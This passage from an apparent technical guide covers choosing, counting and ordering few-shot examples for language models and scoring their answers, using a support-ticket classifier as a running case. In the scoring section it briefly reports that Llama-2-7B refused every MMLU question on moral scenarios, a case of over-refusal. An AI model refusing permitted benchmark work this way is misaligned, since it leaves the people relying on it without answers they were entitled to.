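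The extra search adds little time. Retrieving 50 examples per input for a whole dataset of film reviews took 36 seconds instead of 30. Training takes a lot of computation, with up to 2.2 million runs of 16 examples each, and it worked well only when it started from EPR's encoders. The gain carries over to other models but can shrink. On GeoQuery, where the model turns questions about geography into code, CEIL beat plain similarity by 6.4 points with GPT-Neo and by 1.4 with Codex, which already scored 91.8% with plain similarity. Transfer between tasks worked mostly when the tasks were similar.

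### Covering the topics of a question

*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* introduced TopicK in September 2025, which looks for variety in what the examples are about. Before any test input arrives, it needs three things: a list of topics for each case in the pool, which GPT-4o helps to assign; a small network that predicts topics from an embedding; and an estimate of how well the answering model knows each topic, based on its zero-shot accuracy on the pool. The score of candidate *d* for input *x* is then

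$$r(x, d) = \sum_t \frac{a_t(x)\, a_t(d)}{m_t}$$

where *a*ₜ measures how strongly topic *t* figures in a text and *m*ₜ is the model's knowledge of it. Dividing by *m*ₜ favours topics that the model knows less well. The final score also includes ordinary similarity. After each pick, TopicK counts only the coverage that a further candidate would add.

One test question asks for the name of organisms that mainly eat plants. The best first example is about carnivores, and a competing method, which selects by the model's uncertainty, adds another about carnivores. TopicK instead adds one about herbivores. The network gives omnivores a slightly higher weight in the question (0.90 against 0.87), but the model's knowledge of herbivores is scored lower (0.75 against 0.85), so herbivores rank higher overall. The correct answer becomes more probable, but the example TopicK adds nearly reveals it by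 stating that herbivores eat plants.

With eight examples, TopicK beat plain similarity in all 36 combinations of six datasets and six models with up to 8 billion weights, by 2.6 points on average. With five examples, it gained 1.4 to 6.7 points on three commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini. CEIL's determinant, without any trained encoder, gained 0.9 points on average in the eight-example comparison, a better result than Ye and colleagues had found. They had used up to 50 examples, and duplicates probably do more harm when there is room for only eight.

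TopicK doesn't run a language model to select examples at test time, and on one dataset it was 37 times faster than the uncertainty method. But it has to process the whole pool of examples beforehand, and each new answering model requires a new knowledge estimate. Without this estimate, TopicK is roughly equivalent to a selector that ignores the answering model, and its gain over plain similarity on Llama-3.2-1B fell from 2.0–3.1 points to 0.5–1.7.

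### Reranking with a separate judge

Song and colleagues left the retriever as it was and added a judge after it. They were interested in Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that generates no text. As *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) describes, it takes a question with fixed types of answer, such as a choice from a set of options, and returns probabilities. Jev itself is proprietary, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), and Song and colleagues used two open models of the same kind, with 4 and 9 billion weights. The procedure is simple:

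1. Retrieve the 20 cases most similar to the test input.
2. For each case, give the judge a description of the task, the test input, and the case with its answer, and ask whether it would be a useful example for classifying the input correctly.
3. Rank the cases by the probability of "true" and put the best ones in the prompt.

The table shows accuracy in percent with eight examples, averaged over five classification datasets.

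| Answering model | Eight nearest | Chosen by 4B judge | Chosen by 9B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64.1 | 67.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.8 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.0 | 81.5 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | 83.3 | 83.0 |

The gain of 3.3 to 6.3 points mentioned earlier comes from the top two rows, where the answering models have 1 to 2 billion weights. The 8-billion-weight models gained 1.2 to 3.5 points.

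In the top two rows, the judge is also larger than the model it helps. It is shown each candidate's answer, so it may well pick candidates whose answer matches the one it would give. The small model would then copy the judge's classification. Ruling this out would require having the judge classify the test inputs directly and comparing the scores.

The averages also obscure a case in which adding examples lowered the score. On SST-2, the film-review task, Llama-3.2-1B scored 89.7% with no examples, 65.5% with the eight nearest examples and 61.1% with the eight that the 4B judge ranked highest.

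The judge doesn't depend on the answering model, so the same ranking can serve any model. To avoid 20 judge runs per test input, Song and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the judge's scores. With four examples, the network raised average accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points on two larger commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. This is weak evidence because each average rests on only 2,500 answers, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. The scores for the network trained on the 4B judge are also identical for the two models on four of the five datasets, which looks like a copying error.

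A model used as a judge has its own prompt, and the layout of that prompt can also change its output. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that reordering the options made such models get decisions wrong that they had previously got right.

### Describing the selection in the prompt

Telling the model why its examples were chosen might help. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on translation between English and German, French or Russian in *Large Language Models Might Not Care What You Are Saying*. Each prompt had four examples, for instance two that shared words with the test sentence and two with similar syntax. A line above each pair identified its type.

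The descriptions improved the translations of two models with about 7 billion weights over a prompt without them, but so did most of the wrong descriptions that Tang and colleagues tried. They swapped the two lines, changed "similar" to "different", and replaced "words" and "syntax" with random nouns, which gave descriptions like "examples with similar nobody". Some of these versions worked better than the correct descriptions.

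They then used the random nouns on nine other datasets, mostly about reasoning, with randomly chosen examples. When three small models reasoned step by step, the version with random nouns did as well as the plain one or better in 25 of 27 tests. The nouns made no clear difference on GPT-3.5.

The small models apparently benefited from the layout, which groups the examples under headings and puts an instruction directly before the test input. Removing one or both headings reduced the gain in most of the translation tests. If a builder changes the layout and the way examples are selected at the same time, they can't tell which change helped, and a gain measured with one template may not hold with another.

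### Measuring usefulness on 200 tickets

For the ticket classifier, the builder can apply EPR's scoring step. Using every sorted ticket as the only example for every other ticket takes 39,800 short runs, or fewer than 4 million tokens. If the model's software reports probabilities, the builder can average the probability of the correct category for each example ticket to find which tickets make good examples in general. Two or three of those could replace the fixed pair. Two hundred tickets are probably too few to train a retriever, although CEIL improved results on GeoQuery with only 404 solved cases.

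With a strong answering model, a judge might add a point or so, which a test on about 200 tickets can't detect. A simple way to avoid duplicates, which takes almost no extra work, is to go down the list of nearest neighbours and skip any ticket whose similarity to one already chosen is above, say, 0.95. For the frozen invoice, this replaces the second Billing ticket with the Technical one.

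## How many examples to give, and in what order

The builder of the ticket classifier could drop both examples or put all 200 sorted tickets into every prompt, which would take only 3,000 tokens at about 15 tokens each. The right number depends on what information the examples need to provide.

### What a few examples tell the model

Examples can clarify a task that the instruction leaves ambiguous. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. Tokyo and Paris are both capitals and their countries' largest cities, so Washington and New York are both reasonable answers. If the examples are Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul, only New York fits. These two examples are more useful here than ten that fit both answers, because they rule out Washington.

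*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) suggested that it hardly matters whether the answers in the examples are correct. Min and colleagues gave six models, the largest of them GPT-3, 16 examples with either correct answers or answers drawn at random from the permitted ones. Random answers lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, on average 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks, and the models usually still did better than with no examples. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the answers with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the answer itself. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible, and what form the text takes.

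Random answers are often right, however (half the time with two categories), so Min and colleagues also tested examples whose answers were all wrong. GPT-J kept 97% of its gain on multiple-choice tasks, but its classification performance fell by nearly 10%. The result also comes from old models and randomly chosen examples. Wrong answers do much more harm when the examples resemble the test input, as the tests of copying showed.

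Correct examples can also do harm. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* used 32 film reviews as examples and edited some to reverse their meaning, for example by changing "I can say" to "I can't say" in front of praise. It changed the answers to match, so every example remained correct. Accuracy on ordinary reviews still fell in all the model families tested, sometimes below the score with no examples. The proposed explanation is that the model treats the negations as part of the rule and applies that rule even to reviews without negations. A builder who fills the ticket prompt with only the trickiest old tickets may have the same problem.

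### Worked solutions in mathematics

Examples for mathematics problems usually include a worked solution as well as the answer. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such solutions still help open models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 on GSM8K and the harder problems in MATH. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around a result.

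On GSM8K, the prompt without examples at first appeared to do worse than the prompt with eight because of how the answers were scored. Popular evaluation tools take the last number in the output as the answer. If the model writes "The trip takes `\boxed{45}` minutes, which is less than 1 hour", these tools extract 1 and mark a correct answer wrong. The worked examples end with a phrase like "So the answer is 45", and a model that imitates this ending puts its answer last.

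Cheng and colleagues changed the rule so that it extracted the number inside the box. In their first comparison, they did this only for the zero-shot prompt, which scored highest but had an unfair advantage. They later applied the corrected rule to all prompts and tried seven ways of choosing the eight examples. For the recent models, most few-shot scores were still no better than zero-shot, and the rest were only slightly better.

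Other tests suggest that these models made little use of the solutions. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" mostly made no significant difference. Solutions written by stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, worked better than the traditional ones but seldom better than no examples. Llama-3.2-1B and two older 7-billion-weight models gained considerably from worked examples, even under the corrected scoring rule. So the solutions can teach a weak model some reasoning, but they mostly show a stronger one the form of the answer, which an explicit instruction and a suitable scoring rule can handle with fewer tokens.

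### Examples for recent models

The models that Cheng and colleagues call strong date from 2024, and models are trained heavily on school mathematics. In tests from 2026 on less familiar tasks, examples still improved performance.

- **Predicting disease.** *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) had models estimate a patient's risk of dementia from medical history. The measure is the chance that a patient who has the disease gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Worked examples raised it from 0.552 to 0.648, while reasoning step by step without examples reached only 0.563. With examples, Qwen3-8B mentioned neurological signs or delirium in 80% of cases, up from 13%.
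- **Pictures that contradict common knowledge.** In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), models often gave almost no probability to the correct count when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. Sixteen examples largely corrected this. Turning on the models' reasoning mode didn't consistently increase the benefit of further examples.
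- **Tracking positions in a network.** *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested closed models on an artificial task with a network of fruit names. GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy with 32 examples. The test turned reasoning off, so it doesn't show whether the model would need examples when it can think first.

A fourth result comes from questions about clock times and calendars in *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026). Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 12.0% without examples to 36.8% with two and 41.4% with eight. GPT-5-nano's score fell from 76.6% with two examples to 65.8% with eight, apparently because more of its answers were missing. The evaluation counted missing answers as wrong, and 478 of the 500 answers arrived in the two-example run, compared with 412 in the eight-example run. Among the answers that did arrive, GPT-5-nano got about 80% right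 in both runs.

Developers' advice mostly fits these findings. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for o3 and o4-mini, recommends trying zero-shot first and adding a few examples only if the output requirements are more complex. It also warns that examples which don't match the instructions may produce poor results. For GPT models, OpenAI suggests a diverse range of examples. Anthropic's 2025 guide *multishot prompting* recommended three to five examples. Its current guide, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, still includes examples among the general techniques, and Anthropic describes them as a reliable way to control format, tone and structure. Anthropic's *extended thinking tips* notes that Claude imitates the reasoning in worked examples, but that letting it reason in its own way may give better results.

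None of this advice comes with published measurements, but it suggests that a sensible default for a reasoning model is to start without examples and add a few when the output has the wrong form or the model misinterprets the task.

### Hundreds and thousands of examples

A task with many categories is different because ten examples can't show each of, say, 77 categories even once. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested five classification datasets with 6 to 151 categories. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama-2-7B by 36.8 points on average and by 50.8 points at most. On several datasets, accuracy kept rising beyond 2,000 examples.

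Retrieval mattered less as the number of examples grew. On Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' queries, examples retrieved with BM25 beat random ones by 51.5 points when the prompt contained only one example, but by 4.9 points when it contained 1,500. The table shows the best accuracy that Qwen2.5-7B reached with any number of examples.

| Dataset | Categories | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
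|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 94.7 | 95.6 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 83.4 | 88.0 |
| NLU | 68 | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 88.6 | 92.8 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 93.2 | 95.2 |

Retrieval scores higher in every row, but the smaller differences may be due to chance because each test set had only 250 inputs. At 90% accuracy, that gives a standard error of about 2 points.

Bertsch and colleagues suspect that the model itself does a kind of retrieval, by attending to the few examples in the prompt that resemble the test input. To check this, they let each example attend only to nearby ones, while the test input could still attend to all of them. Accuracy barely changed. This supports their explanation, because it suggests the model didn't need to process the examples together as one large collection. The explanation also accounts for why choosing examples in advance matters less once the prompt contains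 most of the relevant ones.

Stronger models seem to need fewer examples. On Clinic-150, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B improved at first but levelled off well before 3,000 examples. Part of their gain came from learning the category names, since they produced fewer invalid names with more examples. These results come from single runs on 2024 models, and a newer model given a list of the valid names might level off sooner.

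At this scale, fine-tuning becomes an alternative. Bertsch and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on far more examples than fit into a prompt gave the highest accuracy on most datasets, though not on Clinic-150 when both methods used the same number of examples. Fine-tuning costs more at the start but makes each request cheaper, because the prompt no longer has to include the examples.

### Fixed examples and caching

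Sending a thousand examples with every request takes less computation if the examples stay the same. Under causal attention, later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so two requests that begin with the same 10,000 tokens have identical internal states for those tokens. The software can store these states after the first request and reuse them for the second, which is called prefix caching. A change to the prompt makes the stored states from that point on unusable, so a change near the end preserves most of them.

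Nearest-neighbour retrieval changes the examples with every request, so it can't use the cache. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, propose a compromise. Most of the examples are random, fixed and cached, and 20 examples similar to the test input come after them. If *c* is the number of cached tokens, *s* the number in the similar examples and *t* the number in the test input, the work done by attention is roughly proportional to

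$$c\,(s+t) + (s+t)^2$$

because each new token has to attend to the cached tokens and to the other new ones. Without caching, it is proportional to the square of the whole prompt's length. As an illustration, take 200 examples and a test input, each 50 tokens long.

| Choice of examples | New tokens per request | Attention work (token pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 retrieved | 10,050 | 101 million |
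| 180 fixed, 20 retrieved | 1,050 | 10.6 million |
| 200 fixed | 50 | 0.5 million |

The hybrid does about a tenth of the work of full retrieval, by either measure.

Golchin and colleagues tested the hybrid with 50 to 200 examples on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using four datasets whose tasks included logical inference, arithmetic and choosing software tools. The hybrid consistently beat random examples and roughly matched or beat the best other method. On TREC with 50 categories, retrieval alone stopped improving after about 50 examples because each addition was less similar to the input, while random selection was still improving at 200. A second version chooses the fixed examples with *k*-means, which sorts embeddings into clusters. It clusters a batch of test inputs and picks the solved cases closest to the centre of each cluster. The software company could use last month's unsorted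 tickets as the batch.

Even a completely fixed set of examples can be selected rather than drawn at random. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a small model to measure how training on each example would adjust a set of task embeddings. They then looked for a set whose average adjustment was close to that of the whole training set. Across nine datasets and 4 to 128 examples, the selected sets beat random ones by about 4% on two open models with 70 to 72 billion weights, and by about 2% on five closed models. The gain is modest, but the selection happens only once and the requests stay cacheable.

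OpenAI advises developers to put reused content at the beginning of the prompt, but how to do this can change between models. From GPT-6.2 on, the API places top-level instructions after the input, so OpenAI's *prompt guidance* recommends putting reusable instructions in a developer message at the start of the input instead.

Using many examples may also reduce the template's influence on the output. Tong and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that an upper limit on this influence falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. The proof doesn't cover prompts that give different wrong instructions with different examples. Tong and colleagues confirmed the pattern only in synthetic experiments, so the choice of format may still matter in a long prompt.

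### Many worked solutions

Bertsch and colleagues mostly studied classification tasks. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts with up to 128 worked solutions on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories. A worked geometry solution is about 30 times as long as a Banking77 example, so a prompt can hold far fewer of them.

Models without a reasoning mode, even Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, gained little or became worse as the prompt included more solutions. Reasoning models mostly improved. Qwen3-14B scored 66.2% on geometry with 16 examples and 73.1% with 128, while writing 24% fewer reasoning tokens. With its reasoning turned off, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 examples.

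Chung and colleagues then checked whether the models use the steps in the solutions. They kept every question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with the one from the first example. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference to Qwen3-14B. With 128, its score fell from 73.1% to 70.6%, a drop of 12 problems on the 479-problem geometry test. The drop is in the expected direction but is weak evidence that the model learned procedures from the examples.

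For each test question, Chung and colleagues retrieved the solved questions with the most similar embeddings and, for comparison, those with the least similar. On Banking77, the most similar examples did better, as usual. On geometry, number theory and the detective stories, averaged over five models, they did worse than both the least similar examples and an unselected set. Two questions about triangles can look alike but need different methods, and a long solution that uses the wrong method for the test question may mislead the model. KATE would have the same weakness on these tasks because it embeds only the question.

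Solutions the model had written itself helped most, outperforming both the dataset's solutions and a stronger model's, even when some of its final answers were wrong. The advantage was smaller for Qwen3-14B than for Qwen3-8B, so it may matter little for the strongest models.

### How many orders there are

A prompt with *k* examples can show them in *k*! orders, where *k*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *k*. Two examples have 2 possible orders, four have 24, eight have 40,320, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so testing every order soon becomes impractical.

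In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four example film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Some models got over 85% right with one order and about 50%, no better than guessing, with another. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the second largest. The rankings of the orders on the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion weights had a correlation of just 0.05, so how well an order worked on one model barely predicted how well it worked on the other.

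The largest GPT-3 already had much steadier scores on this task, averaging 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, compared with 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter version. On a harder task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, its standard deviation was still 7.3 points.

### Order compared with selection

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering examples with the effect of choosing different ones. For each dataset, they drew 10 random sets of examples, arranged each set in 10 orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test inputs. They measured the effect of order by the standard deviation across orders of the same set, and the effect of selection by the standard deviation across sets for a given ordering. They tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights and GPT-5-nano.

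| Standard deviation in points | Order | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tests | 1.97 | 2.25 |
| AG News (sorting news) | 2.73 | 2.75 |
| DBPedia (sorting encyclopedia entries) | 2.68 | 3.08 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.68 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5-nano, average over tasks | 2.34 | 1.98 |

On average, changing the examples moved scores only 14% more than reordering them. The difference was about 9% in classification tasks and 46% in tasks where the model writes out a solution. If scores across orders have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of ten orders would typically differ by about 6 points.

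The two effects probably differ more than they appear to. Some answers are close to a toss-up, and any change to the prompt can flip them. If 100 of the 500 answers were like this, scores would vary with a standard deviation of 1 point even if no order were better than another. This noise adds to the variation in both columns and pushes their ratio towards 1. The example sets were also drawn at random, so the comparison doesn't show that order matters as much as the difference between random and retrieved examples, which reached 13 points for KATE.

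Order also seems to matter less in long prompts, at least for classification. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. The important exception is sorting the examples by category, which lowered accuracy by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples from Clinic-150. A spreadsheet export sorted by category would create this problem, and shuffling the rows fixes it.

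For worked solutions, by contrast, Chung and colleagues found that results varied more between five random orders as the number of examples grew, both for models with a reasoning mode and for those without.

### Choosing an order

A builder can choose an order with a development set, which is a set of solved cases kept apart from both the examples and the final test:

1. Fix the examples and draw, say, 32 random orders.
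2. Run each order on the development set.
3. Keep the one with the highest accuracy.
4. Measure its accuracy on new test inputs, because a winner's score is partly luck.

Li and colleagues tried up to 128 orders of the examples. In classification, trying 16 to 32 was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order in hindsight, and the results stopped improving at about 250 development cases. That percentage overstates the benefit, because the accuracies they plot for classification range only from about 54% to 58%, so an average order would already reach more than 90% of the best order's accuracy. The search gains a few points and takes 8,000 runs of the model with 32 orders and 250 cases. It also has to be repeated for each task, since an order chosen on GSM8K did no better than average on MATH, and vice versa.

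Lu and colleagues found a way to choose without any solved cases. They noticed that bad orders usually make the model give nearly the same answer to everything. Their method runs each order on a set of unlabelled texts, counts the share *p*ᵥ of texts that the model puts into each category *v*, and computes the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy is high when the model's answers are spread evenly across the categories. If the model puts 90% of tickets into Billing and 5% into each of the other two categories under one order of examples, *H* is 0.39. If the shares are 40%, 35% and 25%, *H* is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. Choosing orders by entropy raised the largest GPT-2's accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%. Choosing them using the correct answers gave 86.1%.

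Lu and colleagues had the model generate the unlabelled texts, but a company with a support desk has plenty of real tickets it can use. The method assumes that the categories are about equally common. If 80% of tickets are about billing, the builder should look for an order of examples that leads the model to label about 80% of them as billing.

Chung and colleagues order worked solutions by their embeddings. The sequence of embeddings forms a path that turns at each example. Each step along the path is the difference between two consecutive embeddings, and the cosine of the turning angle at an example is the cosine similarity between the step into it and the step out of it.

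The method looks for an order in which the examples form a path with short steps and small turns, on the theory that models, like students, benefit from gradual transitions. Across three kinds of mathematics problem, total turning correlated with accuracy at −0.55, which accounts for about 30% of the variation in accuracy. On geometry, the smooth order raised GPT-5.2's score from 76.0% to 81.2% with 16 examples, and from 75.4% to 80.8% with 64. With 128 examples the gain was only 0.2 points, although order should have mattered most there.

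In a further test, smooth orders beat deliberately jagged ones in all 16 comparisons. The jagged orders also kept similar examples close together, so grouping alone doesn't explain the result. This is better evidence for avoiding abrupt turns than for expecting smooth orders to beat ordinary shuffled ones. The method takes less than a minute on a standard processor.

### Whether the most similar example should come last

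A common recommendation is to put the most similar example directly before the test input, because models tend to give more weight to what comes last. This bias also affects which category they choose. However, *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) puts the most similar example first by default and tests the reverse order as a variation.

The measured differences between orders are small. KATE's scores on Natural Questions stayed within 1.2 points across the orders that Liu and colleagues tried, and Bertsch and colleagues found no significant change on any dataset when they shuffled retrieved examples. *D.Va* (2025) ranked its examples by a usefulness score and compared ascending, descending and random order. The best and worst orders differed by 0.6 points on Llama-3.2-1B and by 0.2 points on Llama-3.1-8B.

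*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests why the average barely moves. The parts of the model that look up matching examples favour late ones, but other parts counteract this. When the researchers disabled those other parts, the model preferred whichever category came last. With all parts working, reordering twelve examples left the average result unchanged, but half of the individual prompts shifted by more than one nat. A shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds of an answer by at least 2.7, which is enough to flip the answer on a doubtful ticket.

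So accuracy gives little reason to prefer either order. Caching is a better reason to put the fixed examples before the retrieved ones, because the software can reuse the fixed part only if it comes first. The builder can leave the retrieved examples in their existing order.

### A procedure for choosing

1. **Start with no examples**, especially with a reasoning model. Read the wrong answers. If the content is right and the form is wrong, change the instruction or the scoring rule first.
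2. **If the model misunderstands the task, add three to five examples.** They should look like ordinary inputs, cover every category if there are only a few, and include a case that settles whatever the instruction leaves open.
3. **If there are dozens of categories, or the categories follow in-house habits, add many more.** Double the number until the gain is too small to measure. Shuffle the categories, keep the examples fixed and put them at the start.
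4. **If the pool contains close matches, add about 20 retrieved examples after the fixed ones.** If only a handful of examples fit, or the requests are too rare for the cache to help, retrieve all of them.
5. **For mathematics and other reasoning, treat worked solutions as an experiment.** A small or old model may gain from a few. A reasoning model may gain from many on an unfamiliar task, preferably with solutions it wrote itself, and the builder shouldn't choose them by the similarity of the questions.
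6. **Search for an order last.** This makes most sense for a small model with few examples, or for many worked solutions, and it takes about 250 further solved cases.

The ticket classifier's builder has only 200 sorted tickets to divide between examples and test inputs. Setting aside 60 as possible examples leaves 140 for testing, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points at 90% accuracy. Comparing prompts with 0, 3, 15 and 60 examples takes 560 runs. Since the three categories have clear names, a strong model will probably do about as well with three examples as with 60. Searching for the best order would require more sorted tickets than the company has, but measuring the entropy of the model's answers requires none. The builder can therefore run all six orders of the three examples on a few hundred unsorted tickets and discard any order that sends nearly everything to one department.

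## Reading and scoring the answer

Every comparison of formats, examples and orders depends on a scoring rule. A poor rule can make a model look worse than it is, as happened when tools took the last number in a worked solution as the answer. It can also make a model look more sensitive to its prompt than it is. If a new template changes only the phrasing of the model's answers, and the rule accepts only the old phrasing, the score drops even though the answers are the same.

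### One output under three rules

Suppose the ticket "I paid for the upgrade, but the export button is still grey" belongs in Technical, and a chat model replies, "This is a technical problem, since the payment went through." A person would mark this as right. Software can score the answer by matching its text against the correct label, comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the allowed answers, or using another model as a judge.

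| Scoring rule | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching text, strictly | Checks whether the output is exactly "Technical" | Wrong |
| Matching text, loosely | Looks for a category name anywhere, ignoring capitals | Right |
| Comparing probabilities | Compares how probable each category is as the first word of the reply | Wrong |
| Asking a judge | Gives another model the ticket, the correct category and the output, and asks whether they match | Right |

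The probability rule goes wrong because the model doesn't start its reply with a category. In an invented example, the model gives "This" a probability of 0.90 as the first word, "Billing" 0.05, "Technical" 0.04 and "Account" 0.01. The software compares only the three categories, so it picks Billing, although the model goes on to write "technical".

Text matching takes little compute and is easy to check, but the builder has to anticipate how the model will phrase its answers. Comparing probabilities always produces one of the allowed answers, which made it a sensible choice for early models that followed instructions badly. A judge model can handle almost any phrasing, but it requires another model run per answer and makes mistakes.

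### When the probabilities and the text disagree

This kind of disagreement was common in the chat models of 2023 and 2024. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows a multiple-choice question on which the most probable first letter was C but the written answer was A. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares the two rules on MMLU, using a prompt that told the models to give only a single letter.

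| Model | Answers on which the rules disagree | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Gemma usually began its reply by repeating "Answer:", so its first token wasn't an answer letter. Using the third token instead made its results only slightly steadier.

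The template can affect the two rules differently. For a set of survey questions, Wang, Ma and colleagues tried a template with a dummy example that ended in "Answer: C". The first-token rule then gave C for about 85% of Llama-2-70B's answers, compared with 32% under a plain instruction to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. Comparing probabilities can also hide refusals. Llama-2-7B refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, but the software could still pick a most probable letter for each one.

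Written answers have to be interpreted, and simple string matching interpreted only 55% of the survey answers correctly. A 7-billion-parameter model interpreted 35% correctly without examples, but 99% after fine-tuning on 1,000 answers that people had labelled.

Written answers also change with the prompt. Wang, Hu and colleagues shuffled the answer options and measured the entropy of each model's answers, which is 0 if the answer never changes and 0.81 if one answer in four is different. Scoring the written answer instead of the first token lowered the average entropy from 1.04 to 0.68 for Llama-2-7B but left it at 0.52 for Mistral-7B.

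### Three biases

Even a model that answers with a category straight away may favour one category whatever the input says. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found three such biases in GPT-3:

- **Majority label bias** favours the answer that is most common among the examples. When the prompt contained four solved factual questions, the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 repeated one of their four answers 50.2% of the time. Such a repeat was correct for only 24.7% of the questions.
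- **Recency bias** favours answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive film reviews and one negative one, in that order, the same model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. With just two examples, swapping them took accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.
- **Common token bias** favours words that are frequent in the training text. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

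The ticket prompt could suffer from the first two. It has no Account example, and its last example is Technical.

These biases mostly shift all the probabilities in the same direction. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, so it labelled many negative reviews as positive. Its probabilities still separated positive reviews from negative ones, so raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made 94% of its answers right.

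### Contextual calibration

Finding the best threshold normally requires labeled examples. Zhao and colleagues estimate the bias without them, using a method called contextual calibration. They replace the test input with a content-free one, such as "N/A", and record the probability the model gives each category. Since "N/A" gives no evidence for any category, any preference must come from the prompt or the model. They then divide the probabilities for each real input by those recorded for the content-free input.

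Take a ticket classifier with only two categories, Billing and Technical. The content-free input gives (0.7, 0.3), and a real ticket gives (0.6, 0.4), so the uncorrected answer is Billing. Dividing gives

$$\frac{0.6}{0.7} \approx 0.857 \qquad \frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 1.333$$

These add up to 2.190. Dividing each by this sum, so that they again add up to 1, gives about (0.39, 0.61), and the answer becomes Technical. In general, if *p*(*c*) is the probability of category *c* for the real input and *p*₀(*c*) its probability for the content-free one, the corrected probability is

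$$q(c) = \frac{p(c)/p_0(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c')/p_0(c')}$$

(Zhao and colleagues rescale the quotients with a different function, but the same category still gets the highest score.) With two categories, the correction moves the threshold for Billing from 0.5 to 0.7, because an empty ticket already gets 0.7 for Billing. A ticket that gets only 0.6 therefore contains some evidence for Technical.

Calibration helped most where the bias was strong. On AG News with four examples, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation across five sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. On film reviews, where the model already scored 93.6%, calibration added only 0.7 points. On one test of logical inference with eight examples, it lowered the score by 0.7 points.

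The corrected score depends on the choice of content-free input. In one film-review test, correcting with "the" raised the score from 66.5% to 69.1%, while correcting with "the man." raised it to 79.4%. Zhao and colleagues average over three inputs, including "N/A" and an empty string. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) notes that the bias estimate can be inaccurate when a task involves several sentences. *Batch Calibration* (2023) addresses this by estimating the bias from a batch of real inputs.

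Calibration, like choosing an example order by entropy, assumes that the categories are equally common. It also needs the model's probabilities at the point where the model gives its answer, so it suits a small classifier better than a model that writes a page of reasoning first.

### The argument of *Flaw or Artifact?*

Hua and colleagues argue that modern models are much less sensitive to their prompts than the literature suggests, and that the reported sensitivity comes largely from the scoring rules. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks, three with multiple-choice questions and three with free answers. For each benchmark they used 12 templates that differed in wording, option labels, or how they asked for the answer.

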